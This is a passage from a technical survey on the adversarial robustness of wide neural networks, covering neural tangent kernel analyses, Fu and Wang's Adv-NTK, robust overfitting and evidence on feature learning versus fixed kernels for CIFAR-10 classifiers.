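|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, one hidden layer | Zero | $R/\sqrt m$, with $R$ set by the data, budget and target loss | At least of order $R^4/\beta^2$, or $\beta^{-(d+1)}$ in the case proved without assuming a robust function | Any that keeps differently labelled examples apart |
| Zhang and colleagues | Shrinks to zero as width grows | Up to $R/m^{1/6}$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\beta)^{1/s}$ | Less than half the smallest distance between examples |
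| Li and Telgarsky | Proportional to $c$, which shrinks to zero | About $B/\sqrt m$, with $B$ growing like $1/c$ | Grows more slowly than the number of examples | Any that keeps inputs within length 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Random, of order 1 | At most $C_0/\sqrt m$, with $C_0$ constant | Between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | Of order $1/\sqrt d$ |

None of the positive theorems contradicts the negative one. Gao and colleagues use networks whose initial output is zero, and the explicit width they prove sufficient is far above Wang and colleagues' upper limit. Zhang and colleagues' width can fall within the range Wang and colleagues permit, but each unit may move further by a factor of order $m^{1/3}$. Li and Telgarsky's networks stay close to their linearisation, but the allowed movement eventually exceeds any constant $C_0$ because the learned part of the output must grow relative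 to the random part.

Gao and colleagues' assumption creates a conflict only when applied to an ordinary random network in high dimension whose units move by no more than $C_0/\sqrt m$, because no robust network exists that close to the initial weights. Training can still approach the best loss in that region, but that loss is high.

### Activation, width and depth

Even without adversarial training, networks with fixed features differ widely in robustness. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied models that fit their training labels exactly through ordinary training. They measured a model's sensitivity at an input $x$ as

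$$\|x\|_2\,\|\nabla_xf(x)\|_2.$$

Multiplying the sensitivity by the size of a perturbation relative to the input gives, to first order, the largest change in the output that a perturbation of that size can cause. A robust model's sensitivity does not grow with the size of the problem. The random ReLU network above has a sensitivity of about $\sqrt{d/2}$.

Bombari and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of a random features model grows at least like $n^{1/6}$ with the number of examples $n$, however many features it has. The proof assumes noisy labels, a number of examples well below $d^{3/2}$ and an activation whose average slope is not zero. Adding parameters therefore cannot make such a model robust, even when it has enough to satisfy Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness.

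Linearised networks can be robust when the activation is even, meaning that $\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$. The sensitivity of such a network with $N$ parameters is of order $\sqrt{nd/N}$, which matches the lower limit in the law of robustness, so the network becomes robust once $N$ reaches about $nd$. Even activations also have an average slope of zero, so the negative theorem for random features does not apply to them. In experiments with random features on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the even activation $z^2$ gave much lower sensitivity than $\tanh(z)$.

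Fixed features alone therefore do not make a network fragile. The result does not show that ReLU networks are robust, since ReLU is not an even function. It also covers only the slope at the original input, and a small slope there does not rule out a damaging perturbation further away.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, examined width and depth, but for random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. They bounded the average change in the output of a lazily trained ReLU network. As width increases, their bound first rises and then falls toward a constant. For a network with $L$ layers of width $m$, the width-dependent part is proportional to $\sqrt m\,e^{-m/L^3}$, which peaks at a width of $L^3/2$, or 500 units for ten layers.

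The effect of depth depends on the variance of the initial weights. If the variance is $1/m$, each additional layer multiplies most of the bound by about 0.71. If it is $2/m$, the bound grows polynomially with depth until the network is wide enough. The decrease in the first case may not be a real benefit, because the smaller weights also shrink the initial output by the same factor per layer, and a smaller change can flip the sign of a smaller output.

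A network can also be robust to random perturbations on average and still be extremely vulnerable to attack, because random changes mostly cancel, as they do in a linear classifier. On a 784-pixel image, an attacker can change the output of the random one-hidden-layer network about 35 times as much as a random perturbation of the same length does on average.

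## A closed formula for infinitely wide networks, and robust overfitting

The convergence theorems limit how low the robust training loss can get, but they do not describe how robustness on new images changes during training. In deep networks, it usually rises and then falls. Fu and Wang derived a formula for the whole course of adversarial training in an infinitely wide network and used it to explain the fall. The formula differs only slightly from the one for ordinary training. But their explanation depends on a simplified attacker, and real networks do not behave as it predicts.

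### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training harms adversarially trained image classifiers, though it rarely harms ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD peaked soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then declined until training stopped at epoch 200. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

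| Data set and per-coordinate budget | Best accuracy under PGD | Final accuracy under PGD | Standard accuracy at the best point | Final standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller data sets, standard accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. The ImageNet results, from further training of a published network, are much noisier.

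While accuracy on attacked new images declines, the network keeps improving on attacked training images. Robust overfitting differs in this way from catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack would reveal on the training images themselves. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack used in training. FGSM training that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still produce robust overfitting.

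Stopping early is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop, and reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 53.3% at the best point of the run. Weight penalties and standard image augmentation did no better. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images raised accuracy clearly, to 59.8%. Wider networks were more robust at both their best and final points, but accuracy still fell between those points.

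Plain PGD training still overfits in this way. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a CIFAR-10 network was most robust at epoch 108 of 200. Lee and Chung found that when test images lose their robustness between the best point in training and the end, the final network still classifies over 95% of them correctly without an attack. Some newer methods avoid most of the decline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one that gives the attacker and the defender different objectives, and that method's final network is about as robust as its best one.

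Most of the linear results covered so far cannot describe robust test accuracy rising and then falling within one training run. The exact error formulas apply only to a fully trained model. Sabelli's training curves assume a fresh example at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

### An attack without a boundary

The usual attacker stops at the edge of a budget, and that edge is awkward to handle in equations for continuous training. Fu and Wang therefore remove the budget. Their attacker starts at a training input $x_i$ and moves it in the direction that raises the loss, for a fixed search time $S$. A speed $\eta_i(t)$, which can change with the training time $t$, controls the strength of the attack. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y_i)^2$, the input moves according to

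$$\frac{dx}{ds}=\eta_i(t)\,\big(f(x)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_xf(x).$$

The error $f(x)-y_i$ then grows at the rate $\eta_i(t)\,\|\nabla_xf(x)\|^2$ times itself. With the slope frozen at its value at $x_i$ in the initial network, as Fu and Wang assume, the error grows exponentially, and the whole attack multiplies it by

$$a_i(t)=\exp\!\big(\eta_i(t)\,S\,\|\nabla_xf_0(x_i)\|^2\big)\;\ge\;1.$$

This attack factor is larger for examples where the initial network has a steeper slope.

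The defender trains the linearised network by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Its score at any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,a_i(t)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where $K$ is the initial kernel. Setting every $a_i$ to 1 gives ordinary training.

The kernel here compares $x$ with the original input $x_i$ rather than the attacked one. Adversarial training in this model therefore gives more weight to the errors on some original examples than on others, and never fits the network at a perturbed point.

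Fu and Wang justify using the linearisation by proving that a fully connected network with a smooth activation approaches it, over any fixed training time, as the number of units in every layer grows. The number of input coordinates also grows, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes negligible compared with the input. In practice the perturbation is small but not negligible, since a budget of 8/255 per coordinate allows a change of about 6% of the length of a mid-grey image.

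### A separate clock for each example

The equation is easy to solve for a single training example. Suppose the kernel value is 1, the initial output is 0 and the target is 1. Ordinary training gives an output of $1-e^{-t}$ at time $t$, and adversarial training gives $1-e^{-2t}$ if the attack doubles the error. At time 1 the outputs are 0.632 and 0.865. Both tend to 1 as $t$ grows, so the attack only doubles the speed of training.

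For several examples, let $\mathbf K$ be the table of kernel values between training inputs, $k(x)$ the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $u_0$ the list of initial errors. The formula is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-k(x)\,\mathbf K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\mathbf K\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,u_0,\qquad \Xi_{ii}(t)=\int_0^t a_i(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The formula for ordinary training is the same, except that $t$ replaces every diagonal entry of $\Xi(t)$. Adversarial training thus gives each example its own effective training time, which grows faster when the attack on that example is stronger.

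Fu and Wang derive the formula by combining many short training steps, adding the matrix exponents. This is valid only if the matrices commute, which here requires the attack factors of correlated examples to keep the same ratios throughout training, a condition the paper does not state. Otherwise the formula is an approximation, although the equation for $df_t/dt$ still holds.

If the attack scales up every training image's error by the same factor, adversarial training follows the path of ordinary training, only faster, but unequal factors change the path. Suppose two similar training images have targets of $+1$ and $-1$. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and a test input midway between them has a kernel value of 0.75 with each. The network starts with zero output, and the attack triples the first image's error but leaves the second's unchanged.

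| Training time | Ordinary: the two images | Ordinary: midway | Adversarial: the two images | Adversarial: midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22, −0.22 | 0 | 0.65, −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.39, −0.39 | 0 | 0.82, −0.28 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.63, −0.63 | 0 | 0.92, −0.63 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.92, −0.92 | 0 | 0.99, −0.95 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.00 |

Under ordinary training, the output midway between the two images is always 0. Under adversarial training it rises to about 0.30, so the decision boundary moves away from the strongly attacked image. By time 10 the boundary is back in the middle.

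Fu and Wang call this return to the ordinary solution "degeneration" and argue that it is the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, the network becomes robust early in training because it fits different examples at different rates. As training continues and every example gets fitted, these differences stop mattering and the robustness fades. Early stopping works because it ends training while the differences still affect the network.

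### Which assumptions produce the return

**Small attacks.** Fu and Wang assume small attacks and suspect that with large ones training could end at a different solution. Their own equations rule this out. Let $u$ be the list of errors on the unattacked training examples. Whatever the attack factors are, and however they vary,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(u^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}u\big)=-2\sum_i a_i(t)\,u_i^2\;\le\;-2\sum_i u_i^2 .$$

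If $\mathbf K$ is invertible, the errors therefore shrink to zero exponentially fast. The score at any other input changes by $k(x)\mathbf K^{-1}$ times the change in $u$, so it ends at its ordinary value. This argument does not use the closed formula, so it also holds when the ratios between the attack factors change.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at a per-coordinate budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets, up to 8/255. This is not clear evidence against a theory presented as most reliable for small attacks, because training at a small budget also changes the network less, which leaves less robustness to lose.

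Fu and Wang's attack has no hard budget and multiplies the existing error. Once the network fits an example exactly, the error is zero and the attacker cannot move the input, however steep the network is around that example. An attacker with a hard budget could still move the input and raise the loss.

Restoring the budget does not give the attack a lasting effect if the slope stays fixed. With a budget of $\epsilon$ and a fixed slope $g_i$, the attacked error is about $|u_i|+\epsilon g_i$, which is still smallest at $u_i=0$. Training does not favor a flatter function, because the analysis ignores any flattening. The attack has a lasting effect only if the attacker can act after the labels are fitted and training can reduce the slope.

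A constant kernel does not by itself make adversarial training return to the ordinary solution. Linear regression has a constant kernel, and the two solutions differ even with a single training example. Let the input be $(3,1)$ and the target 1. Ordinary gradient descent from zero ends at the weights $(0.3,\,0.1)$, while the adversarial loss is lowest at $(1/3,\,0)$ for any positive attack budget below 3 per coordinate. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but an attack of 0.5 per coordinate can shift the first one's prediction by 0.20 and the second's by 0.17.

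The closed formula assumes squared loss, but classifiers usually train with a logistic-type loss, under which the outputs on separable data grow without limit and never reach a target. The linearisation theorem covers many such losses. However, it holds only for a fixed training time, while the return to the ordinary solution occurs in the limit of unlimited training time.

For linear classifiers with a Euclidean budget, the ordinary solution has the largest robust margin, so returning to it does not reduce robustness. Returning to it therefore explains a loss of robustness only if the earlier solutions were more robust, which the formula does not guarantee. In the two-image example, the second image has an output of only −0.05 at time 0.5, so almost any attack would change its predicted label.

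Degeneration also predicts a larger loss of robustness than Rice and colleagues observed. A network that had fully returned to the ordinary solution would have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, but their overfitted CIFAR-10 network still had 48.6%. Their network might not have trained for long enough to return fully. But an ordinary network is vulnerable on its training images too, while a network undergoing robust overfitting keeps improving on attacked training images. This suggests that it is moving towards a solution specific to the attacked training set, and not back towards the ordinary one.

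### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang also turned the formula into a training method for infinitely wide networks, called Adv-NTK. The method adjusts the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ directly instead of simulating an attack on the examples that define the kernel.

1. Split 12,000 CIFAR-10 images into 10,000 that define the kernel model and 2,000 for validation.
2. Start with all the settings at zero, one for each of the 10,000 images and ten classes.
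3. Attack a batch of validation images with PGD, and adjust the settings to lower the squared loss on the attacked images.
4. Repeat step 3 for 50 batches.

The table compares Adv-NTK with the plain kernel, the ordinary solution after unlimited training, and with finite networks adversarially trained on all 12,000 images. It gives test accuracy under 10-step PGD at a per-coordinate budget of 8/255, for fully connected networks (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs).

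| Layers | Finite MLP | Plain kernel, MLP | Adv-NTK, MLP | Finite CNN | Plain kernel, CNN | Adv-NTK, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| 4 | 26.44% | 3.61% | 23.01% | 10.39% | 1.68% | 25.57% |
| 5 | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% | 11.12% | 1.65% | 23.48% |
| 8 | 10.00% | 8.23% | 20.91% | 10.00% | 2.55% | 16.14% |
| 10 | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |

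Adv-NTK is far more robust than the plain kernel at every depth. The choice of how far to fit each example can therefore make a model with fixed features much more robust. Fu and Wang conclude that $\Xi$ captures the robustness adversarial training provides.

The experiment does not establish this, because Adv-NTK does not check whether an attack could produce the settings it chooses. In the theory, every clock runs at least as fast as in ordinary training, but the method can set any clock to any value. The method also stops very early, after fifty steps of length 0.1. These steps can move the 100,000 settings by a total Euclidean distance of at most 5, or about 0.016 each if spread evenly. Much of the gain may come from early stopping alone. Fu and Wang could have measured how much the separate clocks add by comparing Adv-NTK with a plain kernel that has a single stopping time, chosen on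 the same attacked validation images, but they do not report this comparison.

The comparison with finite networks is also less favourable than it looks. The deepest finite networks scored 10%, which is chance for ten equally common classes, and the convolutional ones were close to chance at every depth. All the finite networks were narrow, with 512 units or 256 channels per layer, and were trained with the squared loss and no image augmentation. The early-stopped networks of Rice and colleagues reached 53% to 57% at the same budget, about twice Adv-NTK's best result, although they had about four times as many training images.

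Comparisons with finite networks that trained well are more informative, because matching a failed network does little to explain why successful networks are robust. In these comparisons, the kernel did much worse. On SVHN at a budget of 4/255, finite CNNs with three to five layers reached 54% to 59% accuracy under PGD, against 23% to 33% for Adv-NTK. Two finite ResNets, a deeper and more practical type of network, reached about 48%, against 33% for the kernel versions. The kernel versions of the ResNets left out a pooling layer that required too much computation, so this second comparison is not exact.

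Even on CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK was competitive only with the final, overfitted versions of the finite networks, not with the best versions reached during training. Fu and Wang suggest that finite networks gain additional robustness from being nonlinear in their parameters, a property that the linearisation removes.

### Kernel regression with a hard budget

*Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) also assumes a fixed kernel but keeps the hard budget. In this model, adversarial training without enough regularisation ends at a worse solution than ordinary training, rather than at the same one.

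They minimise the squared error under the worst attack within a small Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, plus a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$. The norm $\|f\|$ measures the size of a function in the space that the kernel defines. For a small budget, the objective is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

Once the function fits the labels, what remains is $\epsilon^2$ times the average squared slope at the training inputs, plus the penalty. The result depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\epsilon^2$:

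- **When $\lambda$ is much larger than $\epsilon^2$** (but still small), the solution is close to ordinary kernel regression.
- **When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\epsilon^2$**, the function becomes flat at every training input.
- **When the two are comparable**, the solution is a compromise.

A function that is flat at the training inputs is robust there, but it has to be steeper between them to get from one label to the next. Suppose the true function is a straight line from $-1$ to $1$, with a training example at each end. The simplest curve that fits both labels and is flat at both ends is $(3z-z^3)/2$, where $z$ runs from $-1$ to $1$. In the middle it is 1.5 times as steep as the line, so it is more vulnerable to perturbations of new inputs that fall there.

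Zhang and Li proved that, for two nearby training points, too little regularisation gives a larger error and a larger maximum slope than ordinary regression, while a penalty of order $\epsilon^2$ makes both smaller. For general kernels, they proved only that too little regularisation increases the maximum slope.

Early stopping can replace the penalty. Zhang and Li ran adversarial training without a penalty on 50 synthetic examples with three coordinates each, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

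| Iterations | Mean squared error on new inputs, no attack | Estimated maximum slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1555 | 0.0294 |
| 1,000 | 0.1357 | 0.0285 |
| 10,000 | 0.1444 | 0.0323 |
| 30,000 | 0.1511 | 0.0353 |

Both measures improve until about 1,000 iterations and then get worse, so a model with fixed features can lose robustness late in adversarial training.

This account fits the observation that networks keep improving on attacked training images better than degeneration does. But it also predicts a larger error on unperturbed inputs, whereas standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly during robust overfitting. The predicted disadvantage did not appear when Zhang and Li tested random noise in place of attacks on MNIST. Even the smallest penalties gave a lower error than ordinary regression (0.16 against 0.21 for 2s against 7s), though they suspect numerical problems.

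The theory also requires a model flexible enough to fit every label and be flat in every direction at every training input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, which makes about 154 million conditions. An infinitely wide network may satisfy them all, but a finite network with fewer parameters generally cannot. The proofs also let the perturbation budget shrink to zero for a fixed training set, so they do not show whether a budget of 8/255 is small enough for the theory to apply.

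Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that infinitely many ReLU networks fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and still have good robust accuracy on new inputs, provided that the attack budget is small, the classes are well separated and the labels are not too noisy. If the probability of each label also varies smoothly enough with the input, the number of parameters needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples. They construct these networks directly and do not show that gradient descent would find them. Explaining robust overfitting therefore requires showing why training ends at a less robust network, for example because it memorises noise in individual images.

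## Does high accuracy require features to change?

The formulas for wide networks hold only while the features stay fixed. The second premise of Loo and colleagues' argument is that a network's features must change for it to reach high standard accuracy. This premise concerns unperturbed inputs, so ordinary training is enough to test it.

Theorems show that high accuracy requires features to change for certain target functions. On images, fixed features can already reach high accuracy, but trained features do better. The best fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 reached 91.2% standard accuracy, while a trained network of the same type reached 96.0%.

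### A target that fixed features learn slowly

Suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The target is the product of three of them, $x_ax_bx_c$, and the learner is not given which of the 166,167,000 possible triples is used. Such a product is called a parity because it depends only on whether the number of $-1$s among the three is even or odd.

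A linear model on $p$ fixed features can produce only the functions in a $p$-dimensional space, and the same space has to serve every possible triple. Different parities are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the shares of variance that the space captures add up to at most $p$. Averaged over all triples,

$$\text{share of variance captured}\;\le\;\frac{p}{166{,}167{,}000}.$$

Capturing half the variance of a typical parity therefore takes at least 83 million features. The same bound applies to a kernel with infinitely many features, with the number of training examples $n$ in place of $p$, because kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(x,x_i)$, which depend on the training inputs but not on the target. With 50,000 examples, the kernel captures at most 0.03% of the variance on average.

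A network with adjustable features needs only three hidden units. With $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$,

$$x_ax_bx_c=-1+\sigma(s+3)-2\sigma(s+1)+2\sigma(s-1),\qquad s=x_a+x_b+x_c.$$

Training still has to find the right three coordinates. This is hard for a pure parity because no single coordinate or pair correlates with the target, so the gradient gives little indication of which weights to increase. It is much easier for a staircase function such as $x_a+x_ax_b+x_ax_bx_c$. The first term reveals $x_a$. Once some units respond to $x_a$, the second term reveals $x_b$, and the third then reveals $x_c$. With a fixed kernel, learning the earlier terms doesn't make the last one easier to learn, and capturing half of its variance still takes about 83 million examples.

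In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared a fully connected network with its own tangent kernel on staircase functions. Beyond about 1,000 training examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's.

The bound is an average over triples, so it does not rule out fixed features that work for a particular triple. A designer who knew the triple could include $x_ax_bx_c$ as a feature, and a linear model would then learn the target quickly.

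### Theorems that separate learned from fixed features

*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) builds on a limit the same group proved in 2019 for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If the number of examples is well between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, a kernel that treats all directions alike learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can express. A single hidden unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ is generally not a low-degree polynomial, so such a kernel needs a number of examples that grows as a high power of $d$ to learn it accurately, while a network only has to find the direction $w$.

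The 2020 paper showed that this disadvantage shrinks when the inputs vary most along the few directions that determine the target. A kernel compares whole inputs, so the directions with the most variation already dominate the comparison. In numerical tests, some changes to the training distribution harmed kernels much more than networks.

The random-features model that Hassani and Javanmard used to study robustness and model size has an even stricter limit. When the inputs are normally distributed and the width, number of examples and input dimension grow in proportion, it learns only the linear part of the target. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, calculated what the first two gradient steps on the hidden weights add. The first step adds at most one useful direction, and only if the target has a linear part. With large enough step sizes,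 the second can add several. It can also find directions in a target with no linear part, such as the centred square of one projection of the input, but only if it reuses the examples from the first step.

All these results assume a particular input distribution. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (October 2026), Barzilai proved a separation that holds for every distribution. This settled an open question that Feldman and colleagues had posed the same year. Each input has $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each block has a rule, such as "bit 4 is on and bit 9 is off", and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule.

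For fixed features, the proof uses dimension complexity, the smallest number of features on which linear classifiers can reproduce every labelling in the family. Earlier work had shown that this number is at least $2^{cm}$ here, for some constant $c>0$. A ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the family to an expected error of $\varepsilon$ in time at most

$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big).$$

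Training starts with one gradient step on the hidden layer, using only the gradient's signs, with noise added to the hidden units' biases. After this step, a few hidden units count how many bits in a chosen set violate a rule. The hidden layer is then frozen, so all the learned features come from that one step. The rest of training fits only the output weights, which makes it a linear model and a convex problem.

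The separation grows faster than any polynomial, but if every hidden constant were 1, the lower bound would exceed the upper bound only beyond 100 million blocks, where inputs have more than $10^{24}$ bits. The network's layout also matches the blocks of the task. The network may misclassify a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, whereas dimension complexity requires the fixed features to allow a perfect classifier. The theorem shows that learned features can have an advantage under every distribution, but it does not estimate that advantage on images.

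### Fixed kernels and trained networks on CIFAR-10

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for exactly computing the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. An 11-layer version with global average pooling, which averages each filter's response over the whole image, reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Finite networks of the same architecture, trained without image augmentation or batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs), scored 5 to 6 points higher than the kernel.

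Lee and colleagues, whom Loo and colleagues cite for their premise, made the comparison more systematically. They first trained finite networks with the squared loss and a small constant learning rate, which should keep the networks close to the kernel. They then allowed larger learning rates, weight decay and early stopping. None of the results in this table use augmentation.

| Architecture | Infinite-width tangent kernel | Finite network, small learning rate | Finite network, tuned training |
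|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.3% | 46.2% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.8% | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 77.0% | 80.6% | 82.4% |

The fully connected kernel outperformed the fully connected network even after the network was tuned. The convolutional network without pooling beat its kernel only after tuning. With pooling, the network beat its kernel even before tuning, but preprocessing the images to reduce correlations between pixels raised the kernel's accuracy to 83.2%, within 2 points of a network given the same preprocessing. Another fixed kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel.

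Networks normally train on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image. Kernels rarely did, because the number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of images. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the computation over many machines and expanded CIFAR-10 to a million images, 20 versions of each original. They compared their results with earlier ones, including those of Lee and colleagues:

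| Architecture, with augmentation | Fixed kernel | Finite network, small learning rate | Finite network, tuned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 84.8% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Myrtle-10, a ten-layer convolutional network with pooling | 91.2% | Not given | 96.0% |

The first two kernels and Myrtle-10 used a fixed set of altered copies with some colour changes, while the finite networks in the first three rows used only random shifts and flips. The kernel in the third row averages 32 predictors, each fitted to a different augmented set. Despite these differences, the comparison suggests that lack of augmentation had considerably lowered the kernels' accuracy. The unpooled kernel gained about 14 points over its tangent-kernel result without augmentation and scored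 about 4 points below the tuned network.

The remaining gap is larger when measured by errors. The Myrtle-10 kernel misclassified 8.8% of test images, more than twice the network's 4.0%.

On other data the gap disappears. Adlam and colleagues also trained the Myrtle kernel on 1.6 million images from a generative model, and it correctly classified 89.1% of the real CIFAR-10 test images. A ResNet-18 trained on images from the same generated collection reached 89.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation, between a ResNet-18 at 43.1% and a newer network at 45.4%. The data match in these comparisons, but the networks' architectures differ from the kernel's.

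Computation limits how much further such tests can go. Computing the Myrtle kernel for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 GPU hours. Each kernel value would take about 2,400 times as much computation at ImageNet's usual resolution as at CIFAR-10's.

### Does feature change cause the gap?

Besides having features that can change, a finite trained network differs from a kernel because its predictions depend on its random initial weights. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose from about 46% to 58%, the same as the kernel, so this randomness explains why the individual networks did worse. Averaging pooled convolutional networks increased their existing lead over their kernels.

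Accuracy gains from tuned training are also ambiguous evidence that features must change. Large learning rates and weight decay can take even a wide network out of the lazy regime, but they may improve accuracy for other reasons too.

Lee and colleagues found a more specific advantage of learned features in convolutional networks without pooling. These networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image, but in the infinite-width limit this sharing has no effect on their predictions. A wide finite network lost accuracy on shifted images as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with weight decay lost it much more slowly. The narrower network appears to have learned to use the shared filters. Pooling builds in much of the same tolerance to shifts, which may be why the fixed kernels with pooling are so much better.

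A more direct test keeps training linear and changes only the features. In one of Loo and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, ordinary linear training reached 34% standard accuracy on the initial kernel and 85% on the kernel learned in 100 epochs of ordinary training. This is strong evidence that the learned features are better for this procedure, but the initial features are probably not as poor as the 34% suggests. Pooling makes linear training from the initial weights extremely slow, and a finite network's random features are a noisy approximation to the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues' linearised pooled network still misclassified more than a tenth of its training images after 10 million steps, and it reached only about 70% on test images, against 77% for the infinite-width kernel.

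The features seem to change mostly early in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found that the kernel of a ResNet-20 changed rapidly at first, then kept changing slowly.

Changing features can also cause overfitting. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, compared networks with their linearised versions on a range of tasks. Some tasks had the same order of difficulty for both kinds of network, even where their accuracy differed widely. On other tasks the full networks did worse than the linearised ones, mostly because their kernels changed in ways that led to overfitting.

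Göring and colleagues go further and argue that how much a network's features change is independent of how well it generalises. They measured change by comparing the tangent kernel before and after training. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's kernel changed about as much with randomly shuffled labels, from which nothing useful can be learned, as with the true ones. On staircase functions, true labels changed the kernel more than shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and had little effect on the test error.

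These results show that a large change in features does not guarantee good features, but not that a network can perform well without any change, and in the same study networks performed much better than their kernels on staircase functions. The amount a kernel changes is also a crude measure, since a small change in the right direction could matter more than a large one in another direction.

Göring and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how well the initial kernel matches the target. Kernel regression breaks a target into components, called eigenfunctions, and learns those with large eigenvalues from the fewest examples. For convolutional kernels, the components with large eigenvalues tend to be smooth patterns and patterns confined to a small area of the image, which are also informative about what a photograph shows. The CIFAR-10 labels therefore lie largely in components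 that the kernel learns from few examples, whereas much of a staircase function lies in components that require many more. In their experiments, a wide ResNet and its kernel improved at similar rates on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 examples, after which the network improved faster.

### How strong the premise is

In principle, a model must change its features to learn some families of targets efficiently, especially targets that depend on a few directions that cannot be identified from the inputs alone. Image classification does not seem to be an extreme case. A well-designed fixed kernel can classify most images correctly, although the best networks still make far fewer errors on CIFAR-10.

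The study that Loo and colleagues cite supports their premise for pooled convolutional networks and for tuned networks without pooling, but not for fully connected ones. For initial kernels as models of adversarial training, low accuracy under attack is a bigger weakness than low standard accuracy. Fu and Wang's plain kernels fell much further behind well-trained networks under PGD at 8/255 than the infinite-width kernels above did on unperturbed images.

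## Kernels during adversarial training, and linear training on learned features

An infinitely wide network keeps its initial kernel, but an ordinary network's kernel changes as it trains, and the learned kernel can support a much better linear model. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Loo and colleagues trained a network normally, froze its features, and adversarially trained a linear model on them. The model reached 76% accuracy under PGD at a per-coordinate budget of 4/255, compared with 52% for adversarial training of the whole network. This result is the best evidence that linear analysis can describe a defence that works, although PGD may overestimate the robustness of this kind of model.

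### Measuring a kernel that changes

The NTK compares two inputs at a time, so researchers measure it by computing its value for every pair of images in a sample. A network with ten classes has ten scores, each with its own kernel. Loo and colleagues averaged the ten kernels into one table for 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class. A complete table for all 50,000 images and every pair of scores would have 250 billion entries.

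To compare two such tables, $K_1$ and $K_2$, they used the kernel distance

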